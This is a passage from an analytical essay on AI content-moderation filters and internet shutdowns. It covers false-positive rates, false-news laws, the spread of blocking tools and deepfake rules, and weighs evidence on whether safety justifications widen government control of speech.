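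There is less evidence on written posts about conflict. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) examines Arabic posts that Facebook removed during the Palestine-Israel conflict. It cites a survey of 200 users, conducted after the fighting of 2021, which found that Arab users perceived Facebook as biased against content supporting Palestine. These perceptions don't show how often the software was wrong, which could only be measured with a sample of all posts, including those Facebook left up.

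### How rare targets produce false positives

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the posts it flags if the posts it looks for are rare. Suppose people publish 10 million posts during a riot and 0.1 percent of them, or 10,000, are unlawful. Suppose also that a classifier catches 95 percent of the unlawful posts and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It would flag 9,500 unlawful posts and 199,800 of the 9,990,000 lawful ones, so only about 4.5 percent of its flags would be right.

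If 1 percent of the posts are unlawful, the same classifier flags 95,000 correctly and 198,000 wrongly, so about 32 percent of its flags are right. Unlawful posts probably become more common during a riot, which makes a larger share of a filter's flags correct. But a riot also brings more angry lawful posts and more news footage of violence, which may raise the share of lawful posts wrongly flagged above 2 percent.

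The example assumes a classifier that finds 95 percent of unlawful posts by flagging about 2 percent of all posts. The real classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues tested performed worse, with only about half of the hateful tweets among the 3.2 percent they scored highest. Gemini's results on Bluesky imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.5 percent of harmless posts. At that error rate and a recall of 0.67, about 4 percent of its flags would be correct if 0.1 percent of posts were unlawful, which is close to the figure in the example.

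A platform can change the threshold or have people check the flags. The table again uses the case where 0.1 percent of posts are unlawful. Its figures are based on the assumptions that reviewers uphold 90 percent of the correct flags and 5 percent of the wrong ones, and that each reviewer checks 100 posts an hour, the speed Tonneau and colleagues use for short texts.

| Threshold | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are right | Removals that are right after review | Eight-hour shifts needed |
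|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 9,900 | 499,500 | 1.9% | 26% | 637 |
| Middle: catches 95%, wrongly flags 2% | 9,500 | 199,800 | 4.5% | 46% | 262 |
| High: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 7,000 | 19,980 | 26% | 86% | 34 |

Human review helps a lot, but at the middle threshold more than half of the removals are still mistakes. Reviewers see so many lawful posts that even a small error rate produces many wrongful removals. The high threshold gives much better results after review and needs far fewer reviewers, but it leaves 3,000 unlawful posts online before review begins. A frightened minister, or a platform penalized only for what it misses, will prefer the low threshold.

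Reviewers can also start with the posts that have the highest scores and the most engagement. Tonneau and colleagues simulated this and estimated that the number of moderators Twitter had reported would prevent only about a quarter of users' exposure to hate. Preventing 80 percent in all eight languages would take about 21,700 moderators. Doing so for English alone would cost 1.3 percent of the company's annual revenue, well below the maximum fine under British law. They conclude that hate speech persists more because of how platforms spend their money than because of technical limits. This is convincing for ordinary months, but a platform cannot hire and train thousands of reviewers on the first night of a riot.

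### What better accuracy would change

More accurate tools would make narrow controls easier to defend, and people who care about free expression have good reason to want them. If a filter removed 9,000 calls to attack a hotel and only 50 lawful posts, most people would prefer it to a blackout, and it would come much closer to meeting the condition the CJEU set for copyright filters. Better tools would also help people whom current filters silence by mistake, such as victims who quote threats and journalists who publish footage of violence.

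The same improvement would make political filtering more effective. A model that can tell a call for violence from a report about one can also tell criticism of a minister from praise, even when the criticism is ironic and a keyword filter would miss it. Crude filters cause political trouble for a government because they also block its supporters, as when Facebook took down the Indian prime minister's video. An accurate political filter would spare those supporters, so the people with the most influence over the government would have less reason to complain. Filters can also favour one side without any instruction from the state. The University of Queensland (2026) reports on a study in which language models' moderation decisions reflected ideological biases that can disproportionately affect certain groups.

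Both arguments are sound, and accuracy tests cannot give a reason to prefer either, because they measure how often a model's output matches people's labels. In the Bluesky test, two researchers labelled each post under the platform's published categories, and a third settled disagreements. Tonneau and colleagues used Twitter's definition of hateful conduct. If a ministry supplied its own definition and its officials labelled the posts, the same model might score just as well while removing different content.

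The wording of a definition greatly affects how much a model flags, even when nobody intends to censor politics. When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed rules and exceptions to the basic category descriptions, the models flagged roughly half as many of the same posts. An official drafting a policy during a riot may well leave out the exceptions for satire, quotation and news.

A ministry's order against "false content about the protests" could be easy to enforce accurately if the ministry treats any death toll above the official one as false. A language model could find such claims more reliably than it finds incitement, because it only has to compare two numbers. If the official toll later proved too low, the model would have removed accurate reports while making very few errors by the ministry's definition.

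Detection of AI-made video has the same limitation. Cakiroglu and colleagues examined 1,059 videos in a database of political deepfakes and estimated that about 39 percent showed the kinds of scene that can pass for real footage, such as speeches and protests. Most of the others were satire or fantasy, such as politicians dancing. Even a perfect detector would flag these, so an order to remove everything it flagged would delete a great deal of political humour.

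## Evidence on whether safety justifications widen information control

Governments that define what a filter should remove usually cite public safety. Critics claim that this justification makes people accept restrictions they would otherwise reject, discourages courts and legislatures from examining those restrictions closely, and lets officials extend them to speech they were not meant to cover.

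Researchers can test whether safety justifications make people more willing to accept a restriction by describing the same restriction to randomly chosen groups and giving each group a different reason for it. If these justifications also weaken scrutiny, judges and legislators should approve measures justified by safety that they would reject if given another reason. If they help restrictions spread, tools introduced for safety should be extended to other kinds of speech more often than tools introduced for purposes such as copyright. The existing experiments mostly test acceptance. The evidence on scrutiny and spread comes from laws and case histories, which seldom have a comparison group.

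### Real dangers behind the justification

Posts and videos have contributed to killings. In 2013, riots around Muzaffarnagar in northern India killed more than 60 people after a video of a lynching in Pakistan spread as footage of the murder of two local men. In 2018, Indian WhatsApp users shared a Pakistani child-safety advertisement that someone had edited to look like a real kidnapping, and mobs killed more than 20 people that year over rumours of child abduction.

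The economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found a similar link in Germany. When anti-refugee posts increased on a far-right party's Facebook page, attacks on refugees rose most in towns where many people used Facebook, and this pattern largely disappeared during local internet or Facebook outages. Their result complicates Poynter's 2019 report that no empirical evidence showed shutdowns to be effective against unrest and rumours. But the German outages were accidental and did not happen during a riot, when people also need warnings and corrections.

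The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit by law any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to violence. Zhang and Sastry decline to call all censorship wrong, because a government may need to limit disinformation to keep the peace.

A government that cannot get specific posts removed may block whole platforms instead. During anti-Muslim riots in March 2018, Sri Lanka's government blocked Facebook and WhatsApp for several days. Facebook had few moderators who could read Sinhala and had left up posts calling for violence, for which it apologised in 2020. Better moderation might have made the block unnecessary. Anyone who opposes every state demand for faster removal has to explain what a government should do when a platform leaves up calls for violence during a riot.

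### Official reasons and observed triggers

Officials gave safety as the reason for most of the shutdowns they acknowledged in 2019. Access Now's report for that year, Taye's *Targeted, Cut Off, and Left in the Dark*, counts 213 shutdowns, of which officials acknowledged 116. The official reason was fake news, hate speech or violent content in 33 cases, precaution in 30, public safety in 24 and national security in 14. These four categories account for 101 of the 116, or 87 percent.

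Observers instead most often recorded protests, military action, communal violence and political instability as the causes. At least 65 of the year's shutdowns took place during protests. Taye concludes that the official reasons rarely match the actual causes. Rosson and Anthonio make the same point about protest shutdowns in 2025. Most of these coincided with protests against the government or by opposition parties, while officials cited national security or public safety.

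The mismatch is weaker evidence of dishonesty than it looks. When a protest turns violent, "protest" can accurately describe the event behind a shutdown and "public safety" its purpose. A campaign group also decided which causes to record. The totals don't show how often officials described a protest shutdown as a safety measure, because all 65 protest shutdowns could be among the 97 shutdowns that nobody acknowledged.

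Individual cases are more informative when the stated danger does not fit the timing or length of the restriction. Chad's government cited security when it blocked social media for 472 days, starting as President Idriss Déby was seeking to stay in power until 2033. The Carnegie Endowment notes that African governments, including democratic ones, have cited disinformation and hate speech to justify shutdowns, but that some shutdowns came during peaceful demonstrations and school exams, when no threat seemed imminent.

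In one British case, the stated reason for a shutdown matched the actual trigger. Taye records that in April 2019 the authorities switched off WiFi in parts of the London Underground to "prevent and deter serious disruption" by climate protesters. Giving this reason openly made the decision easier to criticise, but the case also suggests that a democratic government can restrict communication during a protest without claiming that lives are at risk.

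Some governments give no reason for a restriction because they deny imposing one. Kenya's regulator said during the protests of June 2024 that it had no intention of shutting down the internet. The country lost connectivity the next day, and providers blamed undersea cables, according to USAGM's *Analysts troubled by trend of internet, social media shutdowns in Africa*. Digital rights groups considered the timing suspicious. If the government did cut access, it chose denial over a safety justification. That choice would be odd if safety justifications worked as well as critics believe.

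### False-news laws in use

Laws against false news show how officials use a safety justification once it has legal force. Malaysia passed its Anti-Fake News Act in April 2018, weeks before an election. The first person convicted was a Danish visitor who had posted a video accusing the police of responding slowly to a shooting. Police also investigated the opposition leader, Mahathir Mohamad, for saying that someone had sabotaged his plane. Mahathir won the election, and parliament repealed the law in 2019.

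In March 2020, Hungary's parliament made it a crime to spread false or distorted claims that could hinder the response to the pandemic. Police opened more than 100 investigations within months. In one, officers took a 64-year-old man from his home after he criticised the government's lockdown policy on Facebook and called the prime minister a dictator. They released him without charge. Apparently few investigations led to prosecutions, but a police visit alone can discourage people from posting.

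In Singapore, any minister who considers a statement false and believes that action is in the public interest can order its correction or removal. The first four orders, in late 2019, all concerned opposition politicians or government critics. The government called this a coincidence. Most orders have required a correction alongside the original post, so readers can compare the two versions.

France's 2018 law against manipulated information had almost the opposite result. It applies only in the three months before a national election, and judges must rule within 48 hours. They can stop the spread of a claim only if it is plainly false, could affect the vote, and is being spread deliberately, on a large scale and by artificial or automated means. In the first case, in May 2019, two opposition politicians asked a Paris court to act against a tweet by the interior minister, who had said that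 protesters attacked a hospital. The court refused, finding that he had exaggerated a real event. The law did not become a means of suppressing the opposition, but it also did little to stop false claims.

These four laws are well known partly because their first uses were controversial, so such laws probably reach political speech less often than these examples suggest. Governments keep passing new laws, however. Culture Custodian's *Uganda's blackout and Africa's quiet normalisation of election-time internet shutdowns* reports that Kenya and Zambia passed laws in 2025 that widened state powers over online activity, and describes such laws as a complement to shutdowns.

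It is harder to tell whether courts scrutinize a restriction less when a government cites safety. Judges usually accept security as a legitimate aim, as they did in the cases on Togo and New Caledonia, but both governments still lost. Wide restrictions also occur without a safety justification. Rajasthan's authorities disconnected about 25 million people to stop cheating in an exam, and the EU's main filtering requirement protects copyright.

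### How different reasons affect public support

Surveys taken after a crisis find many people willing to accept a platform block. Ipsos' *Social Media Ban* (2019) surveyed 19,823 adults in 27 countries a few weeks after Sri Lanka's government blocked social media following the Easter bombings. Sixty percent of respondents agreed that temporarily cutting off social media in a crisis was acceptable to stop false information, but 62 percent also agreed that a cutoff was unacceptable because so many people rely on these platforms for news.

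| Country | Acceptable, to stop false information | Unacceptable, because people need the news | Must have agreed with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 88% | 61% | At least 49% |
| United States | 65% | 57% | At least 22% |
| Great Britain | 69% | 51% | At least 20% |
| France | 63% | 47% | At least 10% |
| All 27 countries | 60% | 62% | At least 22% |

The last column follows from the other two, because the shares in each row add up to more than 100 percent. It suggests that many people respond to whichever consideration the question mentions. Ipsos did not assign the reasons at random, and people tend to agree with survey statements, so the table cannot measure how much the safety reason adds. The Indian respondents were also more urban, educated and wealthy than India's population as a whole.

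In Africa, people are more willing to restrict false content than to restrict access. According to Good Authority's *Africans are embracing digital media but they're wary of the downsides*, 76 percent of respondents in 18 countries supported government bans on false information and 70 percent supported bans on hate speech, but only 45 percent supported bans on whatever the government disapproved of. Quartz's *Africa's digital economy isn't compatible with internet shutdowns* reports that, on a separate question in the same surveys, 48 percent chose protecting unrestricted access to the internet and 36 percent chose letting the government regulate it.

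If people elsewhere think similarly, a ministry will win support more easily for a filter against falsehoods than for a blackout. Sixty-two percent of the African respondents also supported limits on messages that criticise or insult the president, so many of them accept limits for reasons other than safety.

Experiments give better evidence about the effect of a justification. Conroy-Krutz's *How Africans Weigh the Benefits and Risks of Media Freedom* describes one in Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Nigeria and Uganda. Interviewers described an imaginary radio station and randomly varied the accusation against it, the accuser and the station's source of funding. People then chose a response, ranging from no action or a written warning to permanent closure. The appendix to the study, *Muzzling the Media?*, reports a sample of 4,975 people, each of whom judged four stations.

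Compared with an accusation of not paying taxes, an accusation of supporting armed groups led people to choose harsher penalties, while accusations of health misinformation, party bias or lies about candidates led them to choose milder ones. The result for hate speech depended on the statistical model. An accusation from the president did not increase support for punishment, even among people who trusted him. The milder penalties for false information are consistent with the 76 percent who would ban it, since people can want a ban and still prefer a warning or a fine to closing a station.

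General alarm about disinformation has a small effect on support for restricting online speech. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, randomly assigned 1,790 Americans to read an alarming article about disinformation, a balanced one, or nothing. The alarming article raised support by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, about a tenth of the standard deviation. The 95 percent confidence interval, 0.01 to 0.38, only just excludes zero.

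The balanced article lowered people's estimate of the threat by 0.81 points but left their support for restrictions unchanged. If fear of disinformation were the main cause of that support, a drop this large should have reduced it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch plausibly expect repeated warnings to have a cumulative effect, but their experiment measured only the effect of reading one article. It would be equally important to know whether reassurance can reverse a cumulative effect like this.

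The seriousness of a post matters more consistently. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025), 2,622 Germans and Americans evaluated fictional posts, and the type and severity of the message shaped most judgments. People widely supported deleting hateful posts but seldom wanted those who wrote them to lose their jobs. In a similar experiment with 2,564 Americans, *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, most preferred to remove harmful misinformation but were more reluctant to suspend the account. A government that asks only for posts to be removed is therefore requesting the kind of measure people accept most readily.

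Zilinsky (2025), in *What we learned about free speech in 2025*, describes research by Emily Kubin and colleagues that may explain these results. Their American participants rejected censorship in principle but supported it for claims they considered both false and harmful. This gives an official who wants a post removed a reason to call it false and harmful. *Public support for misinformation interventions depends on perceived fairness, effectiveness, and intrusiveness* (2025) found that perceived fairness predicted support for a measure better than perceived effectiveness did, and that labels were more popular than removals.

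Losing internet access may not reduce people's support for government shutdowns. Garimella and colleagues paid 246 people in rural India to go without the internet for 48 hours. Support for shutdowns was 84 percent before and 87 percent after. The study had no control group, 93 percent of participants were men, and only about one in ten people approached agreed to take part, so participants probably depended on the internet less than most people. One participant said, "If the government bans it, that must be for our benefit only," which illustrates how trust in a government can lead people to support a shutdown almost regardless of the stated reason.

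Public support for safety justifications can also fall. In the United States, the share of people who want the government to restrict false information online fell from 55 percent in 2023 to 51 percent in 2025, according to Pew figures that Brown reports in *Fewer People Support Censoring False Information Online*. In a January 2025 executive order, President Trump accused the previous administration of censoring speech under the "guise" of fighting misinformation, according to AEI's *Declining support for policing online falsities buttresses an executive order*. Yet his own administration used a different safety justification nine months later, when his attorney general defended the removal of the ICEBlock app by saying that it put immigration agents at risk.

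### Tools that spread and tools that stayed narrow

Blocking systems have moved from child protection to other uses in both democracies and autocracies.

| Tool | First purpose | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanfeed, run by the British operator BT since 2004 | Blocking pages that show child sexual abuse | Courts ordered BT to block copyright infringement from 2011; orders against BT and other operators covered fake luxury goods from 2014 |
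| Finnish police blocking list, under a 2006 law | Blocking foreign child abuse sites | In 2008 police added a Finnish site that criticised the list |
| Russian blocking register, 2012 | Child abuse, drugs and suicide | From 2014 prosecutors could block calls to unauthorised protests without a court order |
| Shared database of terrorist content, announced in 2016 | Material from groups on a UN sanctions list | Videos and manifestos of other attackers, after the Christchurch shootings of 2019 |

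Russia is the clearest example of blocking spreading to political content. Within weeks of the 2014 change, authorities blocked three independent news sites and the blog of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The British extension was much more limited, because rights holders had to persuade a judge each time. The Finnish case is less clear. The site published links to pages on the secret list, and a court later accepted the block, but the block also kept readers from using the site to check its author's claim that the police had blocked lawful sites.

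The terrorist database may have become fairer as it grew. It originally relied on the UN list and so focused on Islamist groups, whereas the Christchurch attacker was a white supremacist. There is no clear evidence that governments have used the database against ordinary protest, but outsiders cannot inspect the material behind the hashes, so the absence of known abuse is only moderately reassuring.

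Other tools have kept to their original purpose. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, still limits the list behind Cleanfeed to child sexual abuse, even though BT adapted the blocking equipment to enforce orders against other content. Hash lists of known child abuse images have remained separate from lists of other content since platforms began using them widely around 2009. These images are illegal almost everywhere, and identifying them seldom requires a political judgment. Germany's parliament passed a law in 2009 to block child abuse sites, but the government never applied it. Parliament repealed the law two years later, after critics warned that blocking could spread to other content.

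Copyright is a good comparison because its tools have spread to new uses without a safety justification. In 2013 and 2014, agents acting for Ecuador's state broadcaster used copyright complaints to get YouTube to remove videos critical of President Rafael Correa. A system that can remove content quickly attracts new users, whatever its original purpose. Finding out whether safety tools spread more often would require listing every filtering and blocking tool at its launch and following all of them, including those nobody writes about.

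Shah (2021) describes how shutdowns spread in India. Authorities imposed them in response to lynchings by mobs that organised on WhatsApp, but also for national security in Kashmir and, later, to deter protests.

### Deepfakes as a reason for new rules

Governments now cite deepfakes for some of the same purposes they used to cite fake news for. None of the experiments described above varied whether the false content was AI-made, so their results don't establish whether mentioning AI increases public support. The wording of the new rules does show whether they cover only synthetic content.

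| Rule | Content covered | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean election law, amended in 2023 | Realistic AI-made campaign material | The 90 days before an election |
| Singaporean election law, amended in 2024 | Realistic fabricated or altered depictions of candidates, whether or not AI made them | From the calling of the election until polls close |
| US Take It Down Act, 2025 | Intimate images shared without consent, real or AI-made | No end date; platforms have 48 hours to remove them |
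| Indian IT Rules, amended in 2026 | Labels for synthetic content; a three-hour deadline for any content in a valid official notice | No end date |

The American law also covers real images, with good reason, because they harm the victim in much the same way. Digital rights groups object to its removal procedure, which requires platforms to decide quickly but doesn't firmly protect people whose lawful images are removed by mistake. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the law himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. He may have been joking, and the law does not cover ordinary criticism.

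India's rules are the clearest case of a government widening its power over information while adding protection from deepfakes. The three-hour deadline applies even to a genuine video of police violence if an official sends a notice about it. The ministry's advisory before the October 2026 protest also combined labels for synthetic content with priority for official complaints.

A rule limited to synthetic content would not cover genuine footage with a false description, such as the video behind the Muzaffarnagar riots. Even a perfect deepfake detector would have missed that video. Officials therefore have a legitimate reason to ask for a broader rule. But enforcing a synthetic-media rule means deciding whether a machine made or altered the recording, which technical evidence can sometimes settle. If the rule also covers genuine footage, somebody has to decide whether the description is true,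 and during a riot that will often be the government.

Courts can also reject a rule aimed mainly at synthetic content. California banned certain deceptive, digitally altered election content in 2024 after a parody video imitated Kamala Harris's voice. A federal judge blocked most of the law within weeks because it restricted too much protected speech, including satire.

### Whether safeguards keep protective rules narrow

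A defined target, an independent trigger, publication, an end date and an appeal can each separate a protective rule from political control. The evidence that they work comes from a few cases and is stronger for some features than for others.

France and Singapore provide the best contrast on the independent trigger. They adopted laws against false statements within six months of each other. A French minister needs a judge to order a removal under the election law, while a Singaporean minister can act first and leave the other side to go to court. But the French law has a much narrower target, and France has stronger opposition parties and courts, so the contrast cannot isolate the effect of requiring a judge. British regulators chose a weaker form of independence for Ofcom's crisis protocols, which let each platform decide whether there is a crisis.

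Publishing orders makes misuse easier to detect but does not prevent it. Singapore's government published its first orders, so people could see that they all concerned opponents or critics. Indian states had to publish their shutdown orders after 2020, and those that complied still cut the internet. In both countries, critics could use the published orders in court.

End dates force governments to justify a measure again, though renewal is common. In 2021 the EU adopted a temporary rule that allowed messaging companies to scan for child sexual abuse, and in 2024 it extended the rule without changing the target, a modest success. But Kashmir's authorities kept renewing restrictions that were supposed to be temporary. An end date seems to work much better when a legislature must vote on the extension than when the official who issued an order can issue another.

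Appeals are often too slow to help during a political dispute. The Singapore Democratic Party, an opposition party, challenged orders it received in December 2019 to correct its claims about employment. The country's highest court ruled partly in its favour in October 2021, more than a year after the general election. The ruling gave later litigants a clearer test, but it came long after voters had read the corrections.

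Researchers could not easily assign these safeguards to governments at random. Governments that accept them are also more likely to restrain themselves without them, so comparing governments that have the safeguards with those that don't would exaggerate their effect. Changes within one country would be better evidence. In November 2025, for example, India began to require a senior official to issue each takedown notice. Researchers could have compared the share of political posts in the notices before and after this change, but the government has not published the notices.
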